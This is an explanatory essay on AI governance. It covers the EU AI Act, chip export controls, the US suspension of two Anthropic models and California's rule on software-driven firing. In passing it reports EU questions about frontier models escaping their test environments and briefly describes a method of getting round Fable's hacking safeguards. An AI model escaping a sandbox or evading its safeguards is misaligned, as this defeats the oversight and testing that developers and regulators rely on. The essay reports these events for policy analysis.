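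A condition of sale can affect work that a developer does long before the sale. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned the sale of AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A general-purpose image tool falls under the ban if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it and its maker lacks adequate safeguards. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) lists the safeguards that legislators had in mind, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its outputs and detecting abuse. A developer could quickly add a filter to a finished model, but it would have to start cleaning the data before training.

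### Whether to stay, and whether to comply everywhere

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied her idea to AI while the AI Act was still a draft. They distinguish a de facto effect, in which companies follow an EU rule in countries that don't require it, from a de jure effect, in which other governments pass similar laws.

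The de facto form depends on two decisions by the developer. It first decides whether to stay in the EU, and it stays if the profit it expects there exceeds the cost of complying. It then decides whether to sell the compliant version everywhere or keep a separate version for Europe. By this point it has already paid the fixed costs of complying, such as designing new tests, so they no longer affect the choice. In symbols, Siegmann and Anderljung's condition for selling one version everywhere is

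*R₁* − *V* > *R₂* − *N* − *D*

Here *R₁* is the revenue outside the EU from the compliant version, and *V* is the extra cost of complying outside the EU. *R₂* is the revenue outside the EU from a separate version, *N* is the cost of making it meet other countries' rules, and *D* is the cost of maintaining two versions. The developer complies worldwide if doing so loses it less money outside the EU than a second version would cost.

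Suppose a new model would earn the developer $2 billion in profit in the EU in its first year and $8 billion elsewhere. These figures and those in the table are invented.

| EU rule | Cost of following it outside the EU too | Cost of treating Europe separately | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell users that they are talking to an AI | $10 million | $1 million | Europe only |
| Remove certain material from the training data | $100 million | $1 billion, for a second training run | Worldwide |
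| Test the finished model for three months before selling it | $2 billion, a quarter of the year's profit there | $5 million, for managing two release dates | Europe only |

The first two rows show the difference between what Siegmann and Anderljung call late and early forking. A notice on a chatbot is a late fork because the developer can show it only to European users and leave the underlying system unchanged. Tesla similarly used a software update to limit its driver-assistance system in Europe while cars elsewhere kept the full version. Different training data is an early fork because it produces a different model. A developer saves money by training a large general-purpose model once and selling it in many products, and a second training run would eliminate most of that saving. A rule that changes the main training run is therefore more likely to spread worldwide than a rule about a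 product feature.

This advantage disappears if the developer can make the European version with a little extra training or a filter. Siegmann and Anderljung treat it as an open question how often that would be enough. It would also disappear if the EU required developers to train on European data, since they would have to make separate versions anyway.

The third row shows why a rule on testing may not spread to other countries even though the model is identical everywhere. The developer can sell the model in America at once and in Europe three months later. The delay costs it $500 million of European profit, but delaying the American release too would only add to the loss. In remarks quoted by Willison (2026), Dean Ball, co-author of the Carnegie proposal to regulate companies instead of models, argues that a frontier model earns well for only a few months before competitors catch up. Ball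 was criticising American limits on access to models, and he added that investors in data centres are counting on a worldwide market. The short earning period makes developers unwilling to hold back a model elsewhere while they wait to sell it in Europe, but investors' expectations make them unwilling to give up the European market altogether.

Some rules can't apply to Europe alone. If the EU set a standard for protecting weights, or limited how fast a developer could build new models, the developer would have to comply everywhere or leave. Let *s* be the share of its worldwide profit that comes from the EU, and *c* the share of worldwide profit that the rule would cost. The developer keeps 1 − *c* if it stays and 1 − *s* if it leaves, so it stays only if

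*c* < *s*

In the example, *s* is 20%. If a rule cost 15% of worldwide profit, the developer would keep $8.5 billion by staying and $8 billion by leaving, so it would stay. If the rule cost 25%, it would leave. The EU can therefore demand a good deal of testing and security from American companies, but it could not impose a long pause, which would cost them more than the European market is worth.

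### How far EU rules have spread before

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the usual precedent. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2019 student thesis which found that 58% of popular websites gave American users the GDPR's rights to have their data erased and to take it elsewhere. Japan, Argentina and New Zealand have adopted similar laws. The website finding is encouraging for the EU, but changing a frontier model costs far more than adding a button to delete an account.

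For AI, Siegmann and Anderljung expected the de facto effect to be strongest where a few multinational companies supply the market and customers see compliance as a sign of quality. They thought the effect was likely for some general-purpose models, depending on whether the final law covered them and whether compliance required changes to training. They thought it was less likely to reach China, because the largest Chinese technology companies mostly sold at home or already had separate products for foreigners. They wrote this in 2022, before Chinese developers began publishing models that people download worldwide.

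Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* agrees that the law affects AI systems outside Europe but predicts only a limited Brussels effect. It defines that effect strictly, as the EU's ability to write rules, acting alone, that become worldwide standards because companies want to sell to its consumers. By that definition, a rule that Google follows in America and DeepSeek ignores in China would be only weak evidence of a Brussels effect.

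CSIS notes that the same companies took part in negotiating both the American state laws and the EU's code of practice. The two could therefore be similar without either government having copied the other, so the similarity is not necessarily an example of the de jure form.

### What the AI Act requires of developers

The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they require every provider, the law's term for a developer that puts a model on the market, to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Most of the Act's rules on high-risk uses such as hiring don't apply until December 2027 or later.

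A model with "systemic risk" brings heavier duties. The law presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. The 20,000 chips in the earlier example would pass it in about six days. The provider must then

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- report serious incidents; and
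- protect the model and the hardware it runs on.

CSIS notes that the EU also counts broader harms than the American bills do, such as large-scale manipulation of the public and violations of rights.

A voluntary code of practice details how providers can meet these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. By August 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral had signed it. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law. No Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories. A company that does not sign must still comply with the AI Act and show in some other way that it does.

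The safety chapter goes further than California's SB 53 in several respects. Signatories must give the Commission a report on a model's risks before they sell the model. They must also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. This includes any theft of the model's weights, which has to be reported in California only if someone is hurt.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, calls the use of outside testers an obligation under the AI Act, as quoted in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), but CSIS points out that the text of the law does not require outside evaluations. The requirement probably comes from the code, which asks signatories to bring in independent evaluators but allows exceptions. If so, a company that has not signed could argue that its own tests are enough.

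### Fines and the first enforcement

The Commission could not enforce these duties in their first year. It gained its powers on 2 August 2026, and they include inspecting models, restricting access to them and fining providers, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Meta reported revenue of about $201 billion for 2025, so its maximum would be

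0.03 × $201 billion ≈ $6 billion

That is about 6,000 times the maximum for a single violation in California. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million, which could include a new laboratory that has raised a lot of money but sold little.

The staff is small for the job. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). On 24 August the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules, sent its first formal requests for information. Andreas Mätzler, whose firm acts as EU representative for foreign developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then, and that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions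 about their heavier duties. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which may help it check what companies say about themselves.

On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires. But the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also asked how the two companies had changed their safety practices and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

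Nobody had reported a fine or an order to withdraw a model by early December. The companies replied to the first round of requests, which shows that a government without a leading laboratory can make American developers answer questions about their safety work, but not that it can make them change a model against their will. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three campaign groups and several researchers ask the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also complain that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to check claims about training compute and test results.

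### How often developers hold models back from Europe

A developer that dislikes a market's rules can also delay a release there, or withhold one model and sell the others. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), measures how often this has happened. GovAI compared release dates in the EU and Britain with those in the United States for 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, then used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay or absence.

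Companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU (about 41) and 7% in Britain (about 26). The report's total of 68 cases therefore seems to count the two markets separately. The researchers attribute 56 of these cases mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. The main regulatory barrier was data protection law, particularly its limits on training with personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video had more problems than text models.

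The two markets have similar data protection laws, and GovAI's researchers attribute the gap between them to stricter enforcement in the EU and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models. Part of the disadvantage to Europeans may therefore come from uncertainty, which regulators could reduce without weakening the law.

Most of the delays did not keep Europeans from the best models. Britain never waited for the top-ranked model on Epoch AI's index. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, although software developers there could use the model from the first day. Delays also became rarer. The researchers found no publicly released model that a company had delayed or withheld in either market in the first five months of 2026. They suggest that American national security policy, such as the export controls of June 2026, may now be the bigger obstacle.

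The attributions to regulation are tentative, because public statements are often the only evidence of a company's reasons, and a company that isn't ready to launch may blame the law. Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU, so it has a large influence on the average. The report gives every release equal weight, regardless of importance, and has not gone through formal peer review.

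The study also provides little evidence about the AI Act's effects. The researchers found no strong evidence that the law had caused delays, but its duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the data, and the Commission had no power to enforce them in that time. They warned that enforcement could create new barriers (Figueiredo, 2026). John Lidiard, one of the researchers, wants policymakers to consider delayed access when they design rules (Markeviciute, 2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*).

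The figures fit the two-decision account fairly well. Developers released 89% of their models in the EU without delay, so they clearly want to stay in that market. When a rule was troublesome, they sometimes delayed the EU release and released the model elsewhere first, as the developer in the third row of the table did. The data cannot show how often they instead changed a model worldwide to comply with EU law, because such a model would be released everywhere on the same day.

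### What a rule on sales cannot reach

The EU has very little to regulate if a developer never offers a model in Europe. The AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and its recitals, which explain the law's purpose, also leave out models that a company uses only for internal work. The San Francisco developer could keep its best model for writing code and running experiments while selling Europeans an older one. A rule on sales would therefore do little about AI that speeds up AI research. Signatories of the code agree to assess risks during development, but this commitment covers models intended for the European market. The incidents that prompted the Commission's November questions happened during tests, so a developer might argue that the law did not cover some of the models involved, but Virkkunen evidently thinks companies must report such incidents.

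Published weights are also hard to control because the Commission could press websites to remove the file but could not recall the copies. The AI Act applies to the company that publishes the weights, and open-weight models with systemic risk are not exempt from the heavier duties. But if a foreign laboratory gives its model away and earns nothing in Europe, *s* is zero and the threat of losing the market has no force. An open-weight developer with paying European customers could still lose that revenue.

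Small countries have the least influence over a developer that can leave. If a country supplies 1% of a developer's profit, the developer would do better to leave once the country's rules cost more than 1% of its worldwide profit. A small market with mild rules may still get models promptly, as Britain mostly has. Governments that want stricter rules can combine their markets, as Norway would by adopting the EU's AI Act. LaForge and Orr's proposal that middle powers jointly require tests and audits relies on the same arithmetic. Five countries that each supply 3% of a developer's profit could together impose rules costing up to 15% of that profit, as long as none offers the developer easier terms.

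## Controls on chips, computing services and model exports

A laboratory that earns nothing in Europe can ignore European conditions of sale, but it still needs chips, and few companies can supply them. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. TSMC buys chipmaking machines from ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States. A government with authority over one of these companies can affect AI development in countries whose developers it cannot regulate directly.

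Chip controls are strong but crude. They reduce a Chinese developer's computing power but do not make the developer test its models or guard their weights. They can improve safety mainly by lengthening the American lead, which allows more time for precautions. The US government has also tried to control access to finished models, including two of Anthropic's in June 2026.

### How a chip export control works

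The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Whether a chip needs a licence depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP). This is roughly the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so

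TPP = 990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The main threshold is 4,800, and the H100 is more than three times over it.

Chip companies can design products that fall just outside a threshold. The 2022 rules also set a threshold for how fast chips exchange data, so Nvidia sold Chinese customers versions with slower connections. In October 2023 BIS replaced that threshold with one for performance density, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Density is TPP divided by the chip's area, and the new threshold also covers smaller chips that a buyer could use in large numbers. BIS also extended licensing to 43 countries because Chinese buyers were getting chips through intermediaries.

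If a chip is over the threshold, the seller must apply for a licence to send it to China, or to a company in any other country that has its headquarters in China. Officials can approve the sale, approve it with conditions or refuse it.

The foreign direct product rule applies American export law to certain goods that foreign companies make with American technology or equipment. Without it, TSMC could avoid the control by shipping chips straight from Taiwan to Shanghai. Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI chip and orders it from TSMC. No American company is a party to the sale and the chips never enter the United States, but TSMC needs an American licence because its factory uses American tools. It has good reason to comply, since it could not keep making advanced chips for long without those tools. The United States can therefore regulate a sale between a Taiwanese company and a Chinese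 one without a treaty. In December 2024, BIS extended its jurisdiction to more foreign-made products and tightened controls on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need (Covington, 2024).

### Smuggled, rented and licensed chips

Chinese developers have still used a lot of American hardware. According to Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which it had either smuggled into China or used remotely in Thailand. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports the allegation and treats it as almost certain. If the allegation is true, K3 is evidence that developers can get around the controls, rather than that they can do without the chips.

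In the best-known smuggling case, Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues summarise reporting in The New York Times that Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. The AI Futures Project thinks enforcement is weak partly because BIS has too little money. It put the bureau's budget at $200 million and cited a proposal to spend another $57 million on a chip registry, random inspections and better tools for investigators.

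A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 chip could rent time on one from a Malaysian data centre, which was easier than smuggling and for years seemed to be legal. The October 2023 rule barred shipments of chips to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China but didn't mention renting out the chips' computing power, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He attributed much of it to ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

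Under a rule that BIS released on 16 November 2026, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. That equals about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 10^15 operations a second each, 750 chips running continuously would take about five months to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and more than four years to reach California's 10^26. A Chinese company can therefore rent enough computing power for experiments and modest models, but not for a frontier training run.

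A Chinese customer could try to stay under the limit by renting 700 chips at each of 20 sites. But National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centres that share workloads, as the sites would have to do to train one model together. Separate sites could still answer customers' questions. The rule also covers chips already in place, so a data centre in Jakarta that bought its chips lawfully needs permission before it starts renting more than the limit to a Chinese customer. Suppliers must ask who a data centre's customers are, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that if the data centre won't say, the law presumes the supplier knows of a prohibited use. Existing providers have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes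 License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

The rule's legal basis is open to challenge. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not an export, just as it had for software used remotely. It also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it authority over such services. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign that BIS thought it needed a new law. BIS now says the practice has been illegal since 2023. That is hard to reconcile with its May 2025 guidance, which, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), treated training models for Chinese companies as a warning sign of possible military use.

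The US government has also loosened the controls. In January 2026 it began allowing Nvidia to sell China the H200, a chip one generation behind Blackwell, with conditions that included third-party review and limits tied to US sales. President Trump also attached a 25% fee, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. That was more than Huawei, China's main supplier, expected to make all year. If all the approved chips had arrived, the exception might have mattered more than smuggling. But none had shipped by May, partly because the Chinese government was discouraging Chinese companies from buying them, and Nvidia later stopped selling H200s to China.

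### What the controls have done to Chinese developers

The most direct evidence of an effect comes from Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, whose remarks to investors leaked in July 2026. He said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model but Huawei could give him only 16,000, or 8%. Huawei expected to make about 750,000 chips in the year for all its customers, so DeepSeek's request would have taken more than a quarter of them. Liang expected the shortage to last at least three years and called it "currently basically unsolvable".

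Liang had a motive to blame hardware for results that disappointed his investors, but he was hardly trying to help American officials defend their policy. His figures are also specific enough to be informative. They indicate a shortage that more spending could not quickly fix, because Huawei doesn't have the chips to sell.

Using figures from 2024 and 2025, the AI Futures Project tentatively estimated that the controls raise the cost of computing for Chinese companies by about 60%. A fixed budget then buys 1/1.6, or 62.5%, of the computing power it would buy without the controls. Assuming a developer's computing power normally grows fourfold a year, this reduction would set it back by about four months.

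Four months would be a large part of a gap that Epoch AI put at seven months on average. But the same forecasters report that in 2025 Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies. At equal prices, the American companies would have had four times as much new computing power, and with Chinese costs 60% higher, they would have had 6.4 times as much. On these figures, the difference in spending mattered more than the controls, although the controls may also have reduced Chinese spending by leaving companies with less to buy.

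Graylin and Rosenwasser argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026) that the export controls have failed. They write that after more than three years of tightening controls, the gap between Chinese and American models has narrowed, and Chinese developers work near the frontier at a fraction of the cost. They also report that on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models went from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% among the top models in 2026. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 likewise concluded that the performance gap had "effectively closed", as quoted in Prospect's *Trump’s Anthropic spat has made the case for AI sovereignty* (2026).

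We can't infer from the narrow gap how wide it would have been without the controls. Chinese developers also had chips they bought before the rules tightened, chips they smuggled or rented, and American models to learn from. The OpenRouter figures are even weaker evidence, since customers may choose a model because it is cheap and they can run it themselves. The record does show that chip controls as leaky as these don't keep China years behind. It is compatible with a delay of several months, about as long as many proposed safety measures need.

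Controls may matter more as AI systems do more of the research. Transformer reports that OpenAI planned to run its automated research assistant on about eight times as much effective computing power as DeepSeek has in total. If more computing power speeds up research, and faster research produces better models, a temporary shortage could leave China permanently behind. This is speculative, and a longer American lead could improve or reduce safety. It gives developers more room for caution, but it could equally help them automate their research sooner.

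### The bills in the defence package

Congress was close to putting much of this policy into law in early December 2026. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add three bills to the annual defence authorisation act (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). He was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed before the final text came out. Congress still had to pass the act, as it has every year for half a century.

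| Bill | What it would do | Gap it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern, and restrict their remote use | Licensed sales and renting |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad | Smuggling |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to match American controls on chipmaking machines | China's own chip production |

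Accounts of the AI Overwatch Act differ on how long the ban would last. Lau and colleagues described a revised version as permanent, while Eastland, writing a few days later, said the ban would last at least 18 months. The act's provisions on remote use could settle the doubt about BIS's November rule by giving the rule clear authority from Congress. The White House helped write those provisions but had not endorsed any of the bills by 11 November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

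On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require some cloud customers abroad to use software that can locate its processors for government audits. Nvidia and other companies had previously called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. The same technology could help countries check compliance with an AI treaty.

The MATCH Act addresses a weakness in American controls, since the Netherlands and Japan also make chipmaking machines that China wants. American toolmakers may not service their machines in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, but the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron may, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. The bill would give allies 150 days to match American controls, after which Washington would impose them through the foreign direct product rule. It would also ban sales of immersion lithography systems, which print patterns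 on chips, anywhere in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC uses these systems for its advanced production, and China makes no equivalent that can produce chips in volume.

ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China, so the Dutch government has a reason to resist. Lawmakers have already softened the bill, which would now let foreign toolmakers apply for American permission to service restricted machines. An earlier version banned servicing outright. If the bill passes, several countries will end up with the same rule, mostly because the United States threatened the others.

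### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026 as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable to the public with safeguards against misuse, especially for hacking, and gave a limited group access to Mythos, which lacks some of those safeguards.

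The order to Anthropic gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. By the company's account, the method was essentially to ask the model to read some software and fix the flaws, and other public models could find the same minor weaknesses. The administration blamed Anthropic's "recklessness". Outsiders cannot determine who was right because the government did not publish its evidence.

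The order covered foreign nationals wherever they were, so it applied to a Canadian engineer in Texas but not to an American on holiday in Toronto. Giving even one foreign national access without a licence would have broken the order, and Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it could not tell which users were foreign. A company can estimate a user's location from the internet connection, but this doesn't reveal citizenship. Many people also use a model through another company's product, in which case Anthropic may not know who they are.

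Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains the legal basis for the order. The Commerce Department sent an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The department cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied the order to citizens of every foreign country. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

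The department relied on the idea of a deemed export to reach foreigners inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a Chinese engineer in California, the law treats this as an export to China. But someone who types a question into Fable sees only the answer, not the weights or the code. BIS itself explained in 2016 that potential access to technology alone does not amount to a release.

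The government might reply that access amounts to release because users can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review counters that a skilled programmer can laboriously reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the regulations expressly exclude finished programs from deemed exports. Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, that a model's individual answers might be controlled technology if they help people make controlled goods, but the letter concerned the models, not their answers. The Biden administration's rule on model weights would have been a firmer basis for an order about the weights themselves, but the Commerce Department was not enforcing it and formally repealed it in November 2026.

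In late June the department let some American cybersecurity organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He kept the option of reimposing the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic also added filters that block more hacking tasks and promised the government access to models before release (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The filters also caught some ordinary programming requests, which Anthropic passed to an older model.

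These terms, which include early access for testing and reports of misuse, resemble what a law on frontier developers would require. The government obtained them from one company in 18 days, without a vote in Congress. Around the same time, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Koonin's claim that no single country can limit which capabilities exist does not quite cover this case. The United States stopped people in every country from using the model that had the capability, although it did not eliminate the capability itself.

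It could do this because Anthropic kept the weights on servers under its own control. Tech Policy Press points out that the technology behind such a model stays in one place while people everywhere use it. The order would have achieved little if Anthropic had published the weights, and the US government could not have switched off an open-weight Chinese model such as Kimi K3.

Officials also need a good process for using this power. Rozenshtein called the order a "standardless export letter", and Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises his argument that no coherent law governs when officials may act or what they must show. Anthropic made a similar complaint, although it supports a statutory power to block unsafe releases. The hearing and court review in the FRONTIER Act would address much of this criticism. The order was also too broad for its purpose,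 because its nationality rule shut out not only any Chinese spies but also French hospitals and American software firms.

### Demands for AI independence

Foreign governments and companies concluded that Washington could cut them off without warning. Some European lawmakers called this American power a "kill switch" and said the EU needed its own AI. Graylin and Rosenwasser list several quick responses. The Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised access without borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese laboratory Sakana promoted a model as free of export-control risk.

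Graylin and Rosenwasser write that none of this was coincidence. That may be true of the advertising, but Z.ai cannot have trained GLM-5.2 overnight, so the order did not lead to the model's creation. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had also built national models on Qwen. The suspension probably strengthened a movement that was already under way.

Neither Washington nor Beijing can take back an open-weight model that a government has downloaded, but the government still needs computers to run it on. Three American companies control 85% of Canada's cloud computing, according to a report by the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project that Prospect cites, and the share is close to 70% in most countries. If the government builds its own data centre, it will probably buy chips that are subject to American export law. A government can therefore avoid American models much more easily than American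 hardware, but doing so often means relying on Chinese developers for the next version.

This matters for safety because users who switch to open-weight models are beyond the reach of any order like the one of 12 June. Each use of the power makes the next one less effective, to a degree that depends on the quality of the alternatives. Graylin and Rosenwasser also argue that the ban locked out most of the leading laboratories' own engineers, because up to 70% of the technical staff are foreign-born. That overstates the effect, because many people born abroad are American citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover. But the department's later exemption for Anthropic's foreign staff suggests that the problem was serious.

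### China's own chips, and cooperation with China

Chip controls also give China a reason to build its own supply. Transformer, which supports the controls, accepts that they speed this up but argues that timing is what matters. The AI Futures Project expected China to produce significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if enforcement stayed mediocre, or in the late 2030s if the United States enforced the rules firmly and extended them to key equipment. If the most dangerous systems arrive before then, the controls will still be restricting China's chip supply, but if they arrive later, the United States may have used up its influence early and face a rival that no longer needs its chips.

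Selling China more chips might not prevent this. When Washington allowed the H200, Beijing steered its companies towards domestic chips even though the H200 was better. Graylin and Rosenwasser see this as a sign that building the most powerful AI as fast as possible is not China's overriding goal. It also suggests that China will pursue self-sufficiency whatever Washington does now, which weakens the case for relaxing the controls to keep China dependent. Earlier controls may have convinced Beijing that it needs its own chips, but lifting them would not necessarily change its mind.

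The effect on cooperation is harder to judge. A country that believes its rival is trying to hold it back has less reason to accept shared limits on AI, particularly limits that would keep it in second place. American politicians encourage that belief when they present the controls as a way to win. Representative Maggie Goodlander, a sponsor of the MATCH Act, said that America, not China, "should lead the world in AI" (Broadband Breakfast, *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*, 2026). But controls also give Washington something to offer in a negotiation. The AI Futures Project would prefer an agreement with China to a race, but favours strict enforcement if no agreement is reached. A president would find it harder to trade away a ban written into law, so the bills in the defence package could make the controls firmer but less useful for bargaining.

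### Which countries have this power

The United States has by far the most leverage over the supply of AI chips, because it has the leading chip designers, several essential toolmakers and a rule that covers foreign factories using American technology. Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan each have companies that the others cannot soon replace, and South Korea has a similar position in memory chips. Any of these four could in principle delay AI development everywhere, including in the United States, but doing so would damage its own most valuable companies, and all four depend on American technology, customers or military protection. The MATCH Act is based on the assumption that they will yield to American pressure.

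China cannot yet deny advanced chips to anyone, but it refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for many electronic and industrial products. In 2025 it responded to American tariffs by requiring licences to export some rare earths. It can also restrict what its own developers publish, which would greatly affect the countries now building on Qwen.

Malaysia and other countries that host large data centres have less power. They can decide who builds there and on what conditions. Malaysia's trade minister, for example, said in November that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. But these countries cannot replace the chips if the United States stops sending them. Britain, Canada, India and Brazil have skilled researchers and large markets, but no comparable control over the supply of advanced chips. Acting alone, they can regulate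 the developers and data centres on their territory and the products sold there, but can do little to slow a training run in California or Hangzhou.

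## Rules on use, and liability for harm

Countries without chipmakers or frontier developers can still regulate how people use AI within their borders. Hospitals have to be near their patients, and most employers, shops and importers are similarly tied to the country, so a rule on use drives far less activity abroad than a rule on training might. Online services are harder to control because they can reach a country's residents without an office or staff there.

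### Dismissals in California and artificial companions in China

California's governor signed the No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947) on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, an employer that relies primarily on software to fire or discipline an employee must have a person corroborate the decision, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). The reviewer can use the data behind the software's output or other evidence, such as witness interviews. If the output is misleading, the employer can't base the decision on it. The employer must give the employee written notice, and the employee may ask what personal data the software used. The state's labor commissioner, its attorney general and local prosecutors can all enforce the law, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026).

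Suppose a warehouse in Fresno uses software from the Toronto firm, built on the San Francisco developer's model, and the software recommends firing a worker for being slow. A manager checks the shift records and finds that a conveyor belt was broken that week. The warehouse would have the same duty to check such a recommendation if the model came from Hangzhou, and the model's developer need not know that the warehouse exists.

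The act has gaps. An employer can claim that it did not rely "primarily" on the software, and a busy manager may approve whatever the software recommends. Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, so the new law does not help rejected job applicants. No employer has had to change anything because of the law yet. PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that another California law, AB 1979, similarly bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment.

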